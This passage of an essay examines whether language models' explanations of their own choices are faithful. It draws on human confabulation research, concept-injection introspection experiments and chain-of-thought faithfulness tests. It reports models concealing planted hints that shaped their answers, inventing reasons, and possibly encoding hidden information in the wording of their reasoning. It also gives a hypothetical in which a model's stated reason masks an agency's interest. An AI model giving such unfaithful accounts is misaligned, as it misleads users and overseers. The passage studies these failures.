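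A reasons vector also can't be identical with a reason state, because it collects a neuron's values from many separate inputs and the network never holds them all at once. The neuron's value during the woman's conversation could be part of a reason state, but a high strength across the sample doesn't show that it was. The first neuron counts in favor of "A is nearer" overall, but its value is 0 when A is cheaper and farther away. If the model recommends A in that case, researchers will have to look beyond this neuron for the reason.

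## Whether a model's report depends on the state it describes

A researcher can read a model's activations without asking it anything, but the woman asked the model why it had recommended flat A. Whether its answer tells her anything about the recommendation depends on what produced the answer. Psychologists have been asking the same question about people for half a century.

### Reasons people give for their own choices

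In the best-known case, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses such results alongside many earlier experiments. In one of these, people wrote essays against their own opinion and came to agree with what they had written. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said that their opinion hadn't changed.

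Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour may be applying a theory about what causes what, much as an onlooker would, rather than consulting any memory of what went on in their heads. Their explanations are then right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Someone who picks a flat for its short commute will correctly say so, but a stranger who has seen the listings could say the same. A language model has learned from a vast number of human explanations and can still read the options it chose between, so it is well placed to explain its choice as the stranger would. If it chose A because the woman had listed A first, it could miss the real cause, as the shoppers did.

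The stocking study may show less than sceptics think. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper could be right that the last pair felt softer to her without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and then asked why. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph. People pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* adds that 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment, and that some people justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase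 Choice Blindness*, these explanations did not differ significantly from genuine ones in certainty or specificity. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that a stated reason is the real one.

Some of these people may have noticed the swap without saying so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 participants and measured their pupils. Participants often noticed swaps without mentioning them, and their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. Someone who notices the swap and justifies the wrong picture anyway is still giving a reason unrelated to their choice. But the failure is in what they report, and it doesn't show that they had no access to what they had chosen.

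### A model that said it had carried the one

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mismatch in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum while a parallel route computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached that answer, its explanation was that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the one and then added the tens.

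This is how a school textbook would explain the sum. It is a valid way to reach 95, and nobody could have faulted the explanation without looking inside the network. One could read the question as a request for any valid method, in which case the model answered it correctly. One could read the woman's question the same way, since "Because it is nearer your work" is a good reason to choose A whether or not the model chose A for that reason.

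### Four conditions on a self-report

An accurate explanation can also be a lucky one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It is *grounded*, which means that it causally depends on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the description would have changed to match.
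3. The dependence is internal and doesn't run through text that the model has already written and can read back.
4. The model first represents the state *as* a state of its own, and doesn't just turn it directly into words.

A model that says it is a transformer may be accurate without being grounded, because it may say so only as a result of training. Lindsey illustrates the fourth condition with a hypothetical case in which researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. That report would be true and would depend on the state, but the model would not have registered anything about itself before saying the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence on this last condition.

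The third condition matters most for the woman. The state behind the recommendation produced the word "A", and the model could read that word, look through the listings again and work out what is attractive about A. If the state had favoured B, the model would have given reasons for B in the same way. An explanation produced this way would depend on the earlier state only through the recommendation, so it would be the same whether distance or price had led the model to recommend A.

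### Planting a state and asking about it

To test for grounding, researchers need to know what state the model is in, so Lindsey put a known state into the model. The method, *concept injection*, starts by recording the model's activations just before it answers a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the resulting pattern for "bread" to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

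A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the concept. Across 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections of the same strength also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Guessing would rarely produce the right word, so the successful reports very probably depended on the injected state.

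In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing any thought and then remarked on how calm the ocean was. The state had affected what the model wrote, but the model did not report it. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may have made up details such as how intense the thought felt.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers came closer to asking the model for a reason. They showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. If they injected the "bread" pattern into its activations before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. Injecting the pattern afterwards, or injecting a different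 concept, didn't have this effect.

The model's claim about its intention depended on an earlier internal state, as grounding requires, but it was false because the researchers had chosen the word. Grounding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to be true, since the model that calls itself a transformer is right without it. The model also failed by making up a story, much as people do when someone hands them the wrong photograph.

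Lindsey also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that resembles the example of the flats more than any of these. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by applying randomly chosen weights to different attributes, as one might weigh commute against rent. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without being shown any of their own choices. This is encouraging, but it concerns a standing tendency rather than what happened on one occasion. Training may also have given the models both the tendency and a separate piece of knowledge about it. The report and the choices would then have a common cause, and changing only the tendency might not change the report. Lindsey mentions a similar case, in which the mechanism that registers whether a model has information about a person or thing seems to run separately from the one that retrieves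 that information.

### What lets a report through

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can report a state that has already passed. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They fixed the text of that exchange in advance and removed the injection before asking about it, so the answer could depend on the concept only through the stored results of the earlier processing, which the model accesses by attention at later positions.

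By default the model nearly always denied that a concept had been injected. It did much better after reading a document that explained how a model might detect an injection. But part of the effect may have little to do with introspection. Injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, yet it moved answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions by more than it moved answers about the injection. Perhaps injection makes the model less certain about anything it was already unsure of. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. In the best condition it almost always recognised "programming", though it never recognised "cats" or "bread".

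Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also read off what the model would have answered at each layer. A strong "yes" built up towards the end of the network, and the last few layers then weakened it. Like the people whose pupils widened, the model had information that it didn't report.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this can happen in Gemma 3 27B. Some features, called evidence carriers, respond to an injection soon after it enters the network. They suppress later "gate" features, which by default make the model report no injection. Naming the injected concept relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers. The base model, trained only to predict text, shows no such circuit, and it reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. The ability appears with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, but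 not with ordinary training on example answers. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, it detected far more injections and gave somewhat more false alarms.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the activation at one of ten labelled positions, or at none, and asked three small models to name the position or answer "none". This removed the need to judge free-form replies. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position.

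| | Model and condition | Reported when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% (noticed and named) | 0 of 100 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| | The same, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| | The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
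| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 66% (right position; chance is 10%) | 12% |
| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44% (right position) | 37% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models had to report something different in each study. The last two rows are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. LLaMA was very sensitive to the labels, and with one shuffled set it reported a change in most of the trials that had none.

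Zou and colleagues then tested whether the report could change without the state it describes. In a run with no injection, they gave the first group of heads the outputs those heads produce when the change is at one position, and gave the later heads the outputs they produce when it is at another. The models named the later heads' position in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first group's position in 3 to 5 per cent, although neither position had changed. A report of a state therefore depends most directly on the parts of the network that read the state, and their outputs can fail to match it.

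These injection experiments show that a model's words can depend on an earlier state that left no trace in the text, so the woman's explanation could in principle be grounded in such a state. They don't show that it was, because none of the injected states was a reason. To test that, researchers would have to keep the listings and the word "A" fixed, change only which consideration decided the choice, and see whether the explanation changed too.

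### When the question changes the state

A question can put a model into a new state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, such as how happy or how focused a model is, and followed eight models through ten-turn conversations. At each turn, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with the probe's scores from before and after the question.

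Asking a model to rate its state shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. Where the ratings and probe scores were correlated, the score before the question accounted for an average of only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for the score after it. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings do seem to depend on the model's internal state. But they mostly track the state after the question, not the earlier state the questioner wanted to know about. They also aren't very specific to the state being rated, since the rating was tied more closely to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

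The woman's question couldn't change the activations behind the recommendation she received, because a language model doesn't recompute earlier positions when new text arrives. But the question did create new activations, and the model might have answered from those. Asking "Was it the distance?" could easily produce a state in which distance seems important, leading to a sincere-sounding yes that depends on that new state.

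### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasons in a *chain of thought* before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that these reasons can omit what influenced the answer. When they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, the models' answers shifted towards the bias, but the models gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

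Chen and colleagues turned this into a standard test in 2025. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint, and when the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young ran the test on twelve models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 per cent, for Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, when the hint told models that they had already given a certain answer.

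By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning from Young's models included an acknowledgement of the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their answers did, and someone in the woman's position usually reads only the answer.

Anthropic had suggested that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. They followed wrong hints less often than right ones, and were more likely to say so when they did. The median gap in openness was about 34 points, or 21 if merely mentioning the hint counted. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely said so.

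A correct hint is harder to interpret, because a model may take the hint, then find good arguments for the answer and rely on both. Measured rates of faithfulness also depend on the judge. Redwood Research couldn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1, and an older Claude model judged the same transcripts to be much less faithful than a newer one did. For the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

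*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between whether an answer is correct and whether the reasoning behind it is faithful, although less faithful answers tend to come with more uncertainty.

### When the reason is part of the computation

An explanation that comes after the recommendation can only describe it. A chain of thought can also influence the recommendation, because the model takes its own text as input. If the model had first written, "A is fifteen minutes from the office and B is forty, so A is better", and then recommended A, the stated reason could have helped cause the recommendation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports the view of Levy and colleagues, who go further and regard a chain of thought as a computational state stored outside the network, not as a message to the reader.

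Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that deleting steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows. A model that recommends A without any reasoning might still switch to B if someone changed "fifteen" to "fifty" in its written reasoning.

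A reason written before a choice can fail to be the one the model acted on. One way this can happen is that the model settles on an answer before it starts writing. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often continue to reason long after they have settled on an answer. This is a particular worry when a model chooses between two flats, because reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, and comparing two listings is easy enough that the model may not need it.

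The text may also affect the model's answer through something other than its meaning. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in the wording of their reasoning. If the choice between "flat" and "apartment" encoded the comparison of rents, the sentence about commuting would help cause the recommendation through that word choice rather than through its meaning.

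The hardest case is one in which the written reason affects the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that a partner agency owns A. The model writes an argument about commuting, and the argument leads it to recommend A. Deleting the argument might change the recommendation, which would show that the stated reason is a cause. But if the agency had owned B, the model would have written an argument for B instead. The model reached its recommendation through the commuting argument, but it wrote that argument because the agency owned A. Davidson's challenge, to say which of several reasons an agent acted on, therefore also applies to the writing of the argument. Editing the text only tests its effect on the answer, so researchers have to change the prompt, as they do in the hint experiments.

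### What a plausible reason is worth

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model should not be credited with explaining a decision just because it produces a plausible rationale. A model may predict what someone will choose, or write a rationale that makes sense of the choice, but to explain the choice, its account must track what actually generated or shaped it. Good predictions on new cases are evidence of the first ability, and readers' judgements of plausibility are evidence of the second. Even together, they are not evidence of explanation, because a predictor combined with a separate system that writes fluent rationales would score just as well on both.

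Wang discusses models that explain *people's* decisions, but the argument also applies to a model that explains its own. Researchers could give a second model the listings and the word "A", and ask it to write the first model's reason. If the second model produces "because it is nearer your work" just as reliably, the plausibility of the first model's explanation is no evidence that the explanation came from the decision. By Wang's standard, anyone who claims more for the explanation must say exactly what it is supposed to track, rule out narrators like the second model with evidence suited to that target, and limit the claim to the cases tested.

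Some people object that prediction is what matters. Wang accepts its value but denies that it amounts to explanation. Prediction and explanation are closer than this suggests. If "because it is nearer" correctly predicts what the model will do when researchers move the office, equalise the rents or swap the order of the flats, those predictions are the kind of evidence that Wang asks for. Others say that an explanation is whatever helps a user to understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts that as an account of useful rationales, and the woman can check whether A is nearer, but checking won't help her if she suspects that the agency's interests decided the matter.

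A third reply is that people confabulate too, so models deserve the same treatment. Wang answers that psychologists treat what people say about their decisions as data to be tested, and this seems right. The comparison is a good objection to anyone who accepts people's explanations without question but dismisses models' explanations, but it doesn't show that either are true.

Another reply is specific to self-explanation. The second model has only the text, while the first has access to its own earlier activations, and the injection experiments show that such access sometimes affects what a model reports. This is a reason to run the comparison rather than assume that the two models would do equally well. The first model's explanation still shouldn't be credited until the result is known, but the model may have told the woman the truth before anyone could confirm it.

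### Dependence and identity

Researchers might establish that her explanation was grounded, meaning that it depended internally on the model's treating nearness as a reason. They would still have to show that treating nearness as a reason is the same state as holding $v$, the pattern they traced in a middle layer of the network.

If the reason state *is* the network's holding $v$, then whatever depends on the reason state also depends on the network's holding $v$. Researchers could test this identity claim by overwriting $v$ with a pattern from a conversation in which the flats were equally far from the office, while keeping the listings and the word "A" unchanged. If the model still gave nearness as its reason, then either the explanation was not grounded or holding $v$ was not the reason state, unless another part of the network had compensated for the change.

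Passing the test would not establish that holding $v$ is the state of treating nearness as a reason. The explanation also depends on the travel times in the listings, the state that registered the woman's question and any gate that let the answer through, and none of these is that state. Changing $v$ would change what the model told her even if holding $v$ were only an earlier state that represents the distances, or a later one that the reason state produces and the explanation draws on.
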